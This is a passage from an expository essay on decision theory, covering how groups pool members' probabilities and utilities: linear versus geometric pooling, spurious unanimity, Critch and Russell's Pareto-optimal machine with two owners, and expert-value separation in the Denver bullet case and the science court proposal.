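2. *If every member thinks events F and G equally likely, so does the group.* Suppose Marta gives both events 0.6, Jonas gives both 0.3, and the group gives F 0.5 and G 0.4. Events in Savage's framework are so finely divisible that, by a theorem of the mathematician Lyapunov, some event H has a probability halfway between those of F and "not G" for Marta, for Jonas and for the group. Marta's probability for H is (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5, and Jonas's is (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5. But the group's is (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55, which contradicts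 the first step.
3. *The group's probability is a weighted sum.* By the second step, it depends only on the members' probabilities for the event in question. Lyapunov's theorem also implies that when everyone's probability for one event is halfway between their probabilities for two others, the group's is too. Only a weighted sum behaves like this everywhere.

Conversely, if the members agree on the probability of each consequence, averaging their probabilities with weights that add up to one gives that same probability. The covariance between beliefs and values is then zero, so Harsanyi's guarantee applies.

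In the two-judge example, the judges disagree about the chances of trade and quiet, so the road isn't a lottery, and a group that chooses the repair no longer violates the restricted condition. A group that gives Judge 1 90% of the weight builds the road, and it also meets the condition. With only these two states and a roulette wheel, the judges agree about an option's chances only if those chances are the same whether or not E happens. The condition therefore doesn't apply to options like the road, whose chances depend on E.

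The theorem also barely restricts the weights. One member may have all the weight, and some weights may be negative. For example, the group could give each judge's utilities a weight of −5 and add 5, which makes trade and quiet worth 0 and the repair worth −1. This group would rather toss a coin between trade and quiet than repair the road, although both judges prefer the repair. Gilboa and colleagues point out that stronger conditions, covering shared preferences as well as shared indifference, rule out negative weights, and that still stronger ones make every weight positive. They see political value in the result because, if pooling were impossible, a government elected by a narrow majority might feel free to ignore everyone else.

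### What averaging does when evidence arrives

Averaging probabilities doesn't fit well with learning from evidence. Suppose two advisers give E probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and their group weights them equally, so its probability is 0.7. A traffic survey then produces a result that both advisers agree is four times as likely if E is true as if it is false.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies everyone's odds on E by four. The first adviser's odds go from 9 to 1 up to 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. The second adviser's odds go from even up to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If the group averages these new probabilities, it gets 0.886. But if it applies Bayes' rule to its original average of 0.7, its odds go from 7 to 3 up to 28 to 3, a probability of 0.903.

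The two answers differ because updating the average amounts to changing the weights. The first adviser had given the survey result a higher probability than the second, so Bayes' rule raises the weight on the first adviser's opinions from 50% to about 60%. A group that averages the advisers' updated opinions instead goes back to 50%. Dietrich notes that letting the weights vary with the members' opinions doesn't help unless one member has all the weight on beliefs. The group can't tell from present opinions how well each person predicted the evidence.

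Dietrich shows the consequences with a new version of the duel. The first man is stronger in one state, the second is stronger in another, and in a third the second has a better weapon. The first man gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The first man has the same utilities as before, but the second is reckless and values losing at 0 instead of −5. Then both learn that nobody has a better weapon. The table shows the group's expected utility for the duel, on a scale where not dueling is worth 0.

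| Method of pooling beliefs | Before the news | After: update, then pool | After: pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Geometric | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Beforehand, a group that averages would plan to hold the duel if it learned that the weapons were equal. Once it learns this and averages again, it calls the duel off. Such a group can't stick to its own plans, and someone could offer it a series of bets that it would accept one by one and be certain to lose on overall. Anyone who controls when the members receive information could also affect the decision by delaying it. (The example ignores the other objections to duels.)

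### Geometric pooling and Dietrich's theorem

Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the group pools before or after updating. The two advisers' odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 have a geometric mean of 3 to 1, so the group's probability is 0.75. After the survey their odds are 36 to 1 and 4 to 1, with a geometric mean of 12 to 1, which is a probability of 0.923. Updating the group's 3 to 1 directly also gives 12 to 1, because multiplying both advisers' odds by four multiplies the geometric mean by four.

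Dietrich proves that pooling beliefs geometrically and values linearly is the only way to meet three conditions together:

- Dynamic rationality: when everyone learns that some event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old ones revised by Bayes' rule.
- Minimal Pareto: if all members hold exactly the same probabilities about everything, and all are indifferent between two options, so is the group.
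- Continuity: small changes in the members' preferences don't cause jumps in the group's.

The group's probability for each state is then proportional to p₁(s)^w₁ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem assumes that the group maximises expected utility and that there is at least one state everyone considers possible. It doesn't hold when there are exactly two states, because learning an event then either settles which state is true or changes nothing, so linear pooling also meets the conditions. This exception doesn't apply to the advisers' example, because the survey result is also uncertain, which makes four states.

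The basic version of the theorem assumes that members' values never change. Dietrich extends it to groups whose values can change, provided each member has a pair of lotteries that only they care about. All the weights, including those on beliefs, can then depend on everyone's values but not on anyone's beliefs. So the theorem doesn't guarantee fully separate pooling, and a group that wants its forecast to be independent of its members' values has to add that as a condition. A stronger learning condition, which covers information that only one person receives, leads to the same rules but requires every belief weight to be positive.

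One drawback of geometric pooling is that the group's probability for an event can depend on how finely the group divides up the states. Suppose two advisers both give E a probability of 0.5. If E is false, drivers will be going around the town either because parking there is expensive or because a new shopping centre has opened outside it. One adviser gives these explanations probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.05 and 0.45. If the only states are "E" and "not E", the group's probability for E is 0.5. If "not E" is split into the two explanations, the geometric means are 0.5 for E and 0.15 for each explanation, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives E a probability of 0.625.

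Both advisers give E a probability of 0.5, but the group gives it a higher one, which violates Gilboa and colleagues' condition. The advisers are indifferent between a bet on E and the same bet against it, but the group prefers to bet on E. Minimal Pareto permits this because the advisers disagree about why E might fail. Linear pooling gives E a probability of 0.5 however the group divides the states. Dietrich doubts that this advantage matters much in practice, since people's own probabilities tend to change when someone describes the possibilities to them in more detail. He also conjectures that a rule can satisfy both his learning condition and Gilboa and colleagues' condition only if it always adopts one member's beliefs, because the rule would have to be both linear and geometric.

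### When agreed probabilities mislead

Whether a group should keep a probability its members agree on depends on how they arrived at it. Mongin gives the example of an urn that holds mostly black balls. Suppose 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Event E is that they draw either no white balls or two. Both draw white.

Each person now reasons that E has happened only if the other also drew white, so both give E a probability of 0.1. Anyone who had drawn black would have said 0.9. An observer who knows the set-up and hears 0.1 from both can infer that both drew white, so their combined information makes E certain.

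Averaging gives 0.1, as does any other method that keeps probabilities everyone agrees on. Geometric pooling also gives 0.1 if the only states are "E" and "not E", but not if the states record who drew what. In that case, the first person gives a probability of 0.1 to "both white" and 0.9 to "only mine is white", and the second does the same with the roles reversed. Each rules out the state the other thinks most likely, and a state that anyone rules out gets a geometric mean of zero. Only "both white" remains, so the group gives E a probability of 1. Geometric pooling therefore recovers the private information here, provided that the states cover what each person might have seen.

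Mongin uses the urn example to argue against his own restricted principle. The two people choose between a prize if E has happened and the same prize if it hasn't. Both bet against E, and their unanimity is genuine because they have the same probabilities and the same wish to win. The principle therefore requires the group to bet against E too, a bet it would certainly lose. More generally, Mongin shows that if the group maximises expected utility, his principle requires it to consider an event more likely than its opposite whenever all its members do.

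The problem arises when members have different private information, the group sees only their resulting opinions, and the members don't hear each other's opinions. If the two people announced their probabilities, each would realise that the other had drawn white, and both would raise their probability to 1. The group could then safely follow them. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of rounds of announcements is always enough.

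Mongin and Pivato later named this problem complementary ignorance. Brandl illustrates it with a race between three horses, which two people at first think equally likely to win. One bet pays if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and another pays the same if horse 3 wins. One person learns privately that horse 1 can't run, and the other learns that horse 2 can't. Each then thinks the two bets are equally likely to pay, and so is indifferent between them. Gilboa and colleagues' condition requires the group to be indifferent too, even though the two people's combined information shows that horse 3 will win. Linear pooling gives horse 3 a probability of ½, while geometric pooling gives it 1.

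The same thing can happen with strict preferences. In an example from Pivato and Tchouante's *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2024), two members and the planner deciding for them each learn something different, and each ends up giving the same event a probability of ¾. The members prefer the option that is better if that event happens, and the restricted condition requires the planner to prefer it too. But combining what any two of the three know shows that the event hasn't happened. Pivato and Tchouante add that the planner could have avoided this mistake, because applying the condition requires knowing the members' beliefs, and the states to which they give zero probability reveal what they have learned.

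Dietrich describes a broader form of the problem, which he calls indirectly spurious unanimity. People might all want Britain to stay in the European Union because they all believe that leaving would harm the economy. But some might believe this because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. They agree on the relevant probability for conflicting reasons. Minimal Pareto excludes every such case because it applies only when the members agree about everything. It therefore never directly obliges a group whose members disagree about anything at all to follow a unanimous preference.

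Geometric pooling isn't a complete remedy, because if one person rules out a state by mistake, the group gives it probability zero whatever the others believe. Members who can talk freely and have no reason to hide anything may do better to share their information before pooling. Brandl thinks complementary ignorance disappears once they have done so. He also suspects that the duellists don't have it at all, because they probably disagree about who would win without either having information that the other lacks.

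### Unanimity that some shared belief could support

In 2014 Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a principle that, according to Brandl, applies more often than the 2004 condition but less often than the full Pareto principle. The group must prefer A to B if every member does, and if every member would still prefer A under some shared probability distribution. They named it no-betting Pareto because it excludes options that people want only as a bet against each other.

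The principle doesn't require the group to favor the road in the two-judge example or the duel, because in each case no shared belief would make both people want it.

But separate pooling can violate this principle with other numbers. Suppose Judge 2 thinks the road better than the repair whatever happens, though not by much:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
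| Utility of trade | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Utility of quiet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility of repair | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of the road | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.525 |
| Expected utility of the repair | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both judges want the road, and both would still want it if they shared any probability for E above 0.8. No-betting Pareto therefore requires the group to build it, but the group chooses the repair. Judge 2's doubts about E don't affect Judge 2's own preference, and they change the group's choice only because the group combines them with Judge 1's strong dislike of a quiet town. Geometric pooling also gives E a probability of 0.5 here, so it leads to the same choice.

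The group's decision is defensible, because if 0.5 is the right probability, the road is a poor bet for Judge 1 and Judge 2 gains little from it. But the judges' reasons don't conflict as they did in the original example, and a group that pools separately still has to accept overruling the judges.

### Weights that don't depend on the case

Gilboa and colleagues' theorem applies to one set of opinions at a time, so a group could meet their condition while changing its weights whenever a member changed their mind. Brandl thinks this makes the theory incomplete. If a group has at least as many members as there are consequences, almost any group utilities can be written as a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so the theorem may rule out nothing.

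Brandl's own theorem concerns a rule that covers every combination of opinions. Its main new condition applies when a group is indifferent between A and B and one member is indifferent between all options. If that member comes to prefer A, and agrees with the group's earlier beliefs about the chances of each consequence under both options, the group must then prefer A too. The theorem also assumes Brandl's weakened version of Arrow's independence condition. The remaining conditions are that the group is indifferent if everyone is, that nobody can impose their beliefs on it, that its preferences change continuously, and that it treats members alike.

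For almost all combinations of opinions, the only rule that remains is to average everyone's probabilities equally and add up their utilities on the 0-to-1 scale. If the group needn't treat its members alike, each person has one fixed weight for beliefs and another for values, as the river town wanted for its hydrologist. Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed separate pooling, but Brandl derives it, using mainly the independence condition to show that the group's beliefs don't depend on its members' tastes.

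Because the rule relies on averaging, it conflicts with Bayes' rule, and complementary ignorance can mislead it. It also infers beliefs from preferences, so it ignores the beliefs of anyone who is indifferent between all options, and a completely disinterested expert would have no influence on the forecast. Brandl concedes that his independence condition is less convincing when the possible consequences change from one decision to the next, because the 0-to-1 scale then changes too.

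### Leaving beliefs out of it

Pivato and Tchouante think that a single theorem shouldn't settle both a group's beliefs and its values. How to pool probabilities is a question about evidence, and the answer may vary with the circumstances. How to weigh people's interests is an ethical question. They therefore look for a Pareto principle that constrains only the group's values.

To do this they use events whose probabilities almost everyone agrees on, whatever else they believe. Marta and Jonas disagree about whether the river will flood, but neither has any reason to think that the seventh decimal place of its highest level, in metres, is more likely to be even than odd. People's probabilities for such events get closer together at later decimal places, provided their beliefs are reasonably smooth. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea to explain why people can agree about a roulette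 wheel without knowing exactly how it works, and the economist Mark Machina named it almost-objective uncertainty.

Pivato and Tchouante consider infinite sequences of options that depend on events of this kind. If every member eventually prefers one sequence to another by a clear margin, the group must not eventually have the opposite preference. If all members rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way, a group meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with no negative weights. Its probabilities can be anything. The result also covers many people who don't maximise expected utility, such as those who judge an option by its worst plausible prospects.

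This principle is compatible with every form of separate pooling that averages utilities, including one that takes all its probabilities from a hydrologist. Complementary ignorance doesn't affect it, since learning that a horse can't run, or that the river has risen, doesn't change the probability of any digit in a distant decimal place. But the principle protects almost none of anyone's actual preferences. No council will ever choose between options that depend on the hundredth decimal of a water level, so the principle matters only for what it implies about the utility weights.

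Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate principle for beliefs, which covers options with only two possible consequences that the members and the group all rank the same way. If everyone maximises expected utility, the group follows its members' unanimous preferences about such options exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, with no negative weights. A group can adopt this principle without the one for values, or the reverse. But the bet on the urn is such an option, so the principle for beliefs leads the group to bet against E.

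### Groups that may withhold judgement

These principles concern what a group should do when its members prefer something or are indifferent. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura also treat everyone's declining to endorse an option as information. People in their model rank one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every probability they find plausible. The impossibility described earlier came from requiring that the group never rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does. Kurata and Nakamura trace the impossibility to spurious unanimity, which can arise even if everyone has the same beliefs.

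Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann in state A and −70 in state B, and for Bob these values are reversed. Both think that state A could have any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8 the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to Ann, so she won't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. Bob won't either, because the reform is worth 10 to him at 0.2. Under the requirement, the group then can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. But their average utility for the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weighs their tastes equally must prefer the status quo whatever it believes. The conflict arises even though Ann and Bob share the same set of probabilities, because they rely on opposite ends of it.

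Kurata and Nakamura therefore apply their requirement only to options on which members' tastes don't differ. The group can then give weight to everyone's utilities, and the requirement constrains its beliefs. However we pick one plausible probability from each member, the group's set of plausible probabilities must include a weighted average of those picks.

For example, suppose the reform is worth 30 in state A and −70 in state B to both politicians, so it beats the status quo only if state A has a probability above 0.7. Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither ranks the reform at least as high as the status quo. A group that adopted Ann's 0.8 as its only probability would choose the reform. The requirement prevents this because the group's set must include a probability between Bob's 0.3 and Ann's 0.6. A set containing only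 0.45 would satisfy the requirement.

If both politicians instead think any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is plausible, the group has to keep that whole range, because they might both pick 0.2 or both pick 0.8. An earlier principle of Danan and colleagues, which also applies only when tastes agree, would have let the group discard part of it. With the whole range, the group, like its members, can't rank the reform against the status quo, so it has to choose between them by some other method.

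## What happens if a group respects every unanimous preference instead?

A group can also keep the Pareto principle at full strength and give up having probabilities and utilities of its own. Each member works out the expected utility of every option from their own beliefs and values, and the group ranks the options by a weighted average of the members' results:

group's score for A = w₁ × E₁[A] + … + wₙ × Eₙ[A]

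Here Eᵢ[A] is member i's expected utility for option A, and the weights are positive and add up to one. In the two-judge example, both judges score the road at 0.8 and the repair at 0.6. The group's weighted averages are then also 0.8 and 0.6, so it builds the road whatever the weights are.

The same reasoning covers every unanimous preference. If every member scores A higher than B, then A has the higher average, and because the weights are positive, the rule satisfies even strong Pareto. No member is a dictator, and the group's preferences can't be cyclic because each option gets a single number. Mongin called this a "mathematically trivial resolution". But many other formulas would also respect unanimous strict preferences, such as ranking each option by the lowest score any member gives it, so a group needs some reason to choose the average.

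### Keeney and Nau's theorem

The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Robert Nau gave such a reason in 2011. They assume that each member accepts expected utility theory for the options, but they don't assume that the group does. They treat the members' expected utilities as features of an option, much as a car buyer treats price and safety. They then require the group's preferences over these features to meet an independence condition from multiattribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that deals with such trade-offs. It follows that the group's expected utility for an option is a weighted average of its members' expected utilities, with weights that the group must choose.

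A simplified argument (a reconstruction, not their proof) shows where the average comes from. Roughly, independence means that the group's attitude to gambles on one member's score doesn't depend on the level of the other members' scores. For two members, this allows a formula with three terms:

group's score = a × E₁ + b × E₂ + c × E₁ × E₂

If the group looks only at its members' expected utilities, c must be zero, as a comparison of two coin tosses shows. The first toss gives both judges a score of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The second gives Judge 1 a score of 1 and Judge 2 a score of 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each judge expects 0.5 from either toss, so the group must value the tosses equally. The formula values them at ½(a + b + c) and ½(a + b), which are equal only if c is zero. A group that dislikes the second toss because it always leaves one judge with 0 would have to consider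 more than expected utilities.

Keeney and Nau don't assume the Pareto principle, though their result is consistent with it. The way they describe the options already implies most of the principle. If the group looks only at members' scores, it must be indifferent between options that every member scores equally, which is Pareto indifference. This leaves only the signs of the weights open. The theorem therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Mongin does, that members' reasons matter as well as their scores.

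The weights also require comparisons between people, as Keeney (1975) had already made explicit in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*. *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis*, which derives the same weighted sum, bases the weights on comparisons of members' utilities and on each member's relative importance or power. It also lets members frame the decision differently, with different events and consequences. One judge could think about traffic hour by hour while the other thinks only about whether the shops survive. Separate pooling needs a common list of states, but the weighted sum needs only one number per option from each judge.

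### A group with no opinion about E

The drawback is that the group has no probability for E. With equal weights, its choices about the road fit a probability of 0.5 or 0.8 equally well, provided that its utilities vary with E to compensate. Offering the group bets on E doesn't settle what it believes, because the probability its bets imply depends on the prize.

Suppose a national fund will pay for new shops in the town if E happens. The shops are worth 0.3 to Judge 1 and 0.1 to Judge 2. At equal weights, the group values the shops at 0.2 if they are certain, and at ½ × 0.8 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.13 if they depend on E. It therefore treats E as 0.13 / 0.2 = 65% likely. If the fund offers a park instead, worth 0.1 to Judge 1 and 0.3 to Judge 2, the same calculation gives 35%. The group would bet on E to win the shops but against E to win the park, so no single forecast of E would match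 both decisions.

The rule also loses the advantage that separate pooling offered the river town. Each member has one weight for both beliefs and values, so the town can't rely on its hydrologist for the forecast without giving the hydrologist's values the same weight. The hydrologist's knowledge can still matter if Marta and Jonas listen and change their own probabilities.

### A machine with two owners

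The rule has a further consequence when a group makes several decisions over time. Andrew Critch studied this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and presented the result again with Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). Both papers describe two parties who build or buy a machine to act for both of them, such as a couple with a domestic robot or two countries with a powerful AI system. Each party has its own utilities and beliefs about how the world works. Before the machine starts, they agree on a policy, a complete plan for what it will do after every possible series of observations.

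A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own beliefs and values, without being worse for the other. We can plot each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Since the machine can choose between policies at random, the points form a convex region, meaning one with no dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's outer edge, and for each point on that edge there are weights for which no other point has a higher weighted average of the two expected utilities. So a Pareto-optimal machine must follow the weighted-average rule, applied to whole policies.

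Critch then works out what this means after the machine has observed something. A policy's expected utility for a party is a sum over possible observations, and in that sum the party's probability for each observation multiplies how well things go for that party afterwards. When the machine chooses what to do after a particular observation, that probability is still there as a factor:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to what the machine observed

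Suppose the two judges have such a machine, which will observe whether E happens and then deliver trade, quiet or the repair. E can now be any event to which they give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The judges start with equal weights. If E happens, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. If E doesn't happen, their weights become 0.2 and 0.8.

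| | Before | After E | After not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Judge 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight on Judge 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score for trade | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score for quiet | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score for repair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The machine delivers trade after E and quiet otherwise, which is option a. Any starting weight on Judge 1 between about 27% and 73% leads to the same policy. A machine that kept the weights equal would deliver the repair in both cases, and each judge's expected utility would be 0.6 instead of 0.8.

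Critch and Russell use an example to prove that fixed weights can fail in this way. A robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and nothing from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, but neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 they would get from sharing. With fixed weights, the robot splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to the person with more weight, whatever its colour. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, one of them expects at most 20.

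### Settling bets

Critch interprets the shifting weights as a way of settling bets. Each person stakes some influence over the machine on their own predictions, and whoever predicts better gains influence. The policy is Pareto optimal only when there is no further bet that both people would want the machine to settle.

The bets can be about things that don't otherwise matter to the decision. Critch and Russell mention two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base an important choice on the answer, but they might still bet $100 on it, and then his birth year would affect who gets the money. Similarly, a machine dividing a budget between two causes would have reason to bet on every football match its owners disagreed about. Nakamura compares group decisions with markets, where traders can do without bets only if they share a plausible belief.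 Alice and Bob have exact and different probabilities, so they share no such belief. Even if their probabilities for red were 51% and 49%, a small bet of cake would appeal to both, provided the robot could cut thin enough slices.

Small differences in forecasting can add up to a large shift in influence. Suppose two owners start with equal weights, and every day one gives rain a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. If it rains on 60 of the next 100 days, the better forecaster's weight rises to about 88%. After 300 days at the same rate, it is above 99%. A rule that has no dictator when the owners adopt it can therefore come close to having one later. The shift slows if the owners also learn from the weather, because their forecasts then become more alike.

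Updating an average of two advisers' probabilities moved only the weight on their beliefs towards the better predictor. Here the weight on the better predictor's wishes moves too. Critch shows why with an imaginary coin that the machine doesn't see. Heads means that the world works as Judge 1 believes and that her values are the right ones to serve, and tails means the same for Judge 2. A single agent who gave heads a probability of ½ and updated by Bayes' rule would act exactly like the two judges' Pareto-optimal machine.

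The coin assigns zero probability to Judge 1 being right about the facts and Judge 2 being right about values. In Mongin's bridge story, the argument that the bridge is good whoever is right relied on excluding the same kind of combination. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction and that many people think it is a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" like this. He adds that someone who acted this way might feel they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

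### Would the loser stand by the bet?

Suppose E happens and the machine is about to deliver trade. Judge 2 gets nothing from trade, while the repair would still be worth 0.6 to him. He can argue that under the equal weights they started with, the repair beats trade by 0.6 to 0.5. Judge 1 would lose by the change, so the preference for it isn't unanimous, but Judge 2 may try to stop the machine.

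If the losing judge can always force the repair, the repair will happen every time. Beforehand, both judges would expect to do better if neither could back out. The original road avoids this problem because the group builds it before anyone knows how people will drive, and their driving then settles the bet. If a machine acts after the observation, either the loser must be unable to interfere with it or the loser must keep a promise not to. Critch and Russell say the gains depend on the parties remaining willing to uphold their contract after its bets are settled. They don't address the case where the parties keep some control over the machine, which they leave to future work.

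The problem is serious for Critch's purpose, which is to make shared ownership of AI attractive enough that countries won't race to build rival systems. The prospect of winning the bets makes sharing more attractive when the countries sign, but a country that later loses most of its influence over the shared system has a strong reason to leave and build its own.

Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee that everyone gains from joining. As Critch points out, a machine that serves only one party is Pareto optimal. If Judge 1's starting weight is 75%, the machine delivers trade after E and the repair otherwise. Judge 2 then expects 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, less than the 0.6 he would get from the repair alone. The bargaining theory of Weerahandi and Zidek (1981) lets each person veto any joint decision that would lower their expected utility, so the group may fail to agree on anything.

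The rule also gives people reasons to lie. Suppose the starting weights are equal, and Judge 1 claims to give E a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8. After E, the weights are proportional to 0.4 and 0.2, so she still gets trade. After not E, they are proportional to 0.6 and 0.8, so Judge 2 has only 57% of the weight, and the repair beats quiet by 0.6 to 0.57. By her real beliefs, Judge 1 now expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 instead of 0.8, while Judge 2's expectation returns to 0.48. Critch lists this kind of misreporting among the problems he hasn't solved.

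### Is this a rational way for a group to decide?

In their review *Toward Rational Social Decisions*, Kadane and MacEachern conclude that attempts to extend Bayesian decision theory to more than one decision maker have generally been unsuccessful. The weighted average also fails if success requires the group to have beliefs of its own. Its defenders can reply that the members already have beliefs, and that a group exists to serve its members, who would all rather have the road than a group with a well-defined belief about traffic.

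A stronger objection is that the group can choose an option when it ranks every possible outcome of that option below the one it turned down. At equal weights, the group ranks the repair (0.6) above both trade for certain and quiet for certain (0.5 each). The road always leads to either trade or quiet, however people drive, yet the group prefers the road to the repair.

The reply is that the weights don't stay equal once E has happened. Judge 1 then has 80% of the weight and trade scores 0.8, so the group has no regrets. This change in weights keeps the group consistent over time, unlike a group that averages its members' updated probabilities afresh after each piece of news. But the reply works only if being right about the traffic should give Judge 1 more say over whether the town ought to want trade or quiet.

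There is a good case for saying yes when two people own a robot. They are dividing something that belongs to them, both accept the terms in advance, and each knows what the other believes. The case is weaker for judges who decide on behalf of a town. Residents who want quiet would lose influence only because a judge who shares their preference was wrong about the drivers. The no-betting version of the Pareto principle avoids this by not requiring the group to honour such bets.

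The rule's choices are also only as good as the members' beliefs. In Mongin's urn example, it selects the losing bet that both people prefer. Critch's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. He suggests that when this assumption fails, a party might trade some of its weight for the other's information.

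## Where have facts and value weights been taken from different people before?

If a group ranks options by the average of its members' expected utilities, it can't rely more on an expert's forecast without also giving more weight to the expert's values. People who design public decisions have often cared more about keeping facts and values separate than about respecting unanimous preferences. Two psychologists separated facts from values for the Denver police in the 1970s, supporters of a "science court" wanted to do so in disputes about technology, and the economist Robin Hanson has proposed doing so for whole governments.

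When experts supply the facts and another group supplies the values, the pooled result can conflict with the second group's unanimous preference. The conflict can come from covariance between that group's own beliefs and values, or from a difference between its forecast and the experts'. Both sources disappear if everyone in the group adopts the experts' forecast.

Even perfect experts may not prevent a conflict if the judges keep their own beliefs. In the two-judge example, the repair beats the new road whatever an expert says about the drivers, as long as the judges' utilities count equally.

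### The Denver bullets

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets because it thought they too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact, stop people more effectively and pass through their bodies less often. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them.

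The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought that each group was doing the other's job. The policy makers were arguing about ballistics, and the ballistics experts were in effect recommending policy. As Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe it, the two psychologists first asked the policy makers what a bullet should achieve. The answers gave them three criteria: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each, and Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings with equal weights. In outline, with all three ratings on a common scale, this gives:

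score = ⅓ × stopping effectiveness − ⅓ × probability of serious injury − ⅓ × probability of harm to bystanders

Hammond and Adelman's method is close to separate pooling, with probabilities from the experts and weights that represent the policy makers' values. The bullet they recommended stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or to threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council both accepted it.

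The new bullet beat the old one on all three criteria, so anyone who believed the experts and cared only about those criteria would have preferred it, whatever positive weights they used. The weights could affect only which replacement was chosen.

The two sides also disagreed about the bullet from the start, so there was no unanimous preference for the method to override, unlike in the case of the two judges, who both wanted the road. The chief wanted stopping power and expected hollow-points to provide it, while his critics wanted fewer injuries and expected hollow-points to cause more.

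Dhami and Mumpower don't mention any comparison between the recommended bullet and the one each participant would have chosen overall. The department's and council's approval is weak evidence that they had no strong objection, but it doesn't show how they ranked the alternatives. Hammond had the tools to check this more fully. In his laboratory work he asked people to judge many cases and used regression to estimate how much weight each person gave to each piece of information. He and Berndt Brehmer also developed POLICY, a computer program that let people compare their weights and see what would happen if they changed them.

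This research also identified a problem related to spurious unanimity. In 1974 Mumpower and Hammond described "false agreement", in which two people with different priorities reach similar judgements because the things they care about usually occur together. It could have arisen in Denver, because the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost impossible to tell apart. If the two ratings rose and fell together, a council member who cared only about injury to suspects would have ranked the bullets almost exactly as one who cared only about bystanders. Pooling their weights wouldn't have overridden their agreement as long as both accepted the experts' ratings, as with the cynics and sentimentalists in Mongin's second bridge story. But equal weights would then have based about two-thirds of the score on avoiding harm, which the policy makers might not have intended.

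### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967 that a panel of scientists should settle the factual questions in disputes about technology, and a US presidential task force drew up a plan for testing the idea in 1976. Scientists on each side would argue only about the facts. Other scientists would act as judges and report which claims held up, and elected officials would decide what to do.

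*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter by the sociologist Allan Mazur, responds to critics who objected that facts and values can't be cleanly separated. He adapted it from an article he wrote with two other scientists, Marino and Becker. Mazur thinks a court needs to remove only the obvious value judgements, because values that every side shares, or that are too subtle to change the decision, do no harm in the factual statements. How many cancers a year a nuclear power plant would cause is a factual question, but the number people should accept in exchange for its electricity is a question of value.

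Mazur was more worried that the two sides would word their claims so that nobody could refute them. If someone alleges that apple juice is harmful, the judges can't rule out every possible harm, so their report may cast doubt on apple juice for no reason. A scientist who opposed supersonic aircraft wanted a court to consider whether the aircraft would reduce ozone by "up to" 20%, which would be true of even a tiny reduction. Precise wording can mislead too. By the usual convention in statistics, a study that finds more cancers among people exposed to radiation shows no "significant" effect if the probability of such a result by chance is 6%, even though the result clearly suggests an effect.

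The plan therefore included a referee, who would collect factual claims from both sides, find out which ones they disputed, and help them agree on fair wording. Mazur tested this role on a dispute about very high-voltage power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker believed that the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people, and four other experts had argued that they wouldn't. The dispute began in 1974, but by 1977 the two sides had had almost no direct contact.

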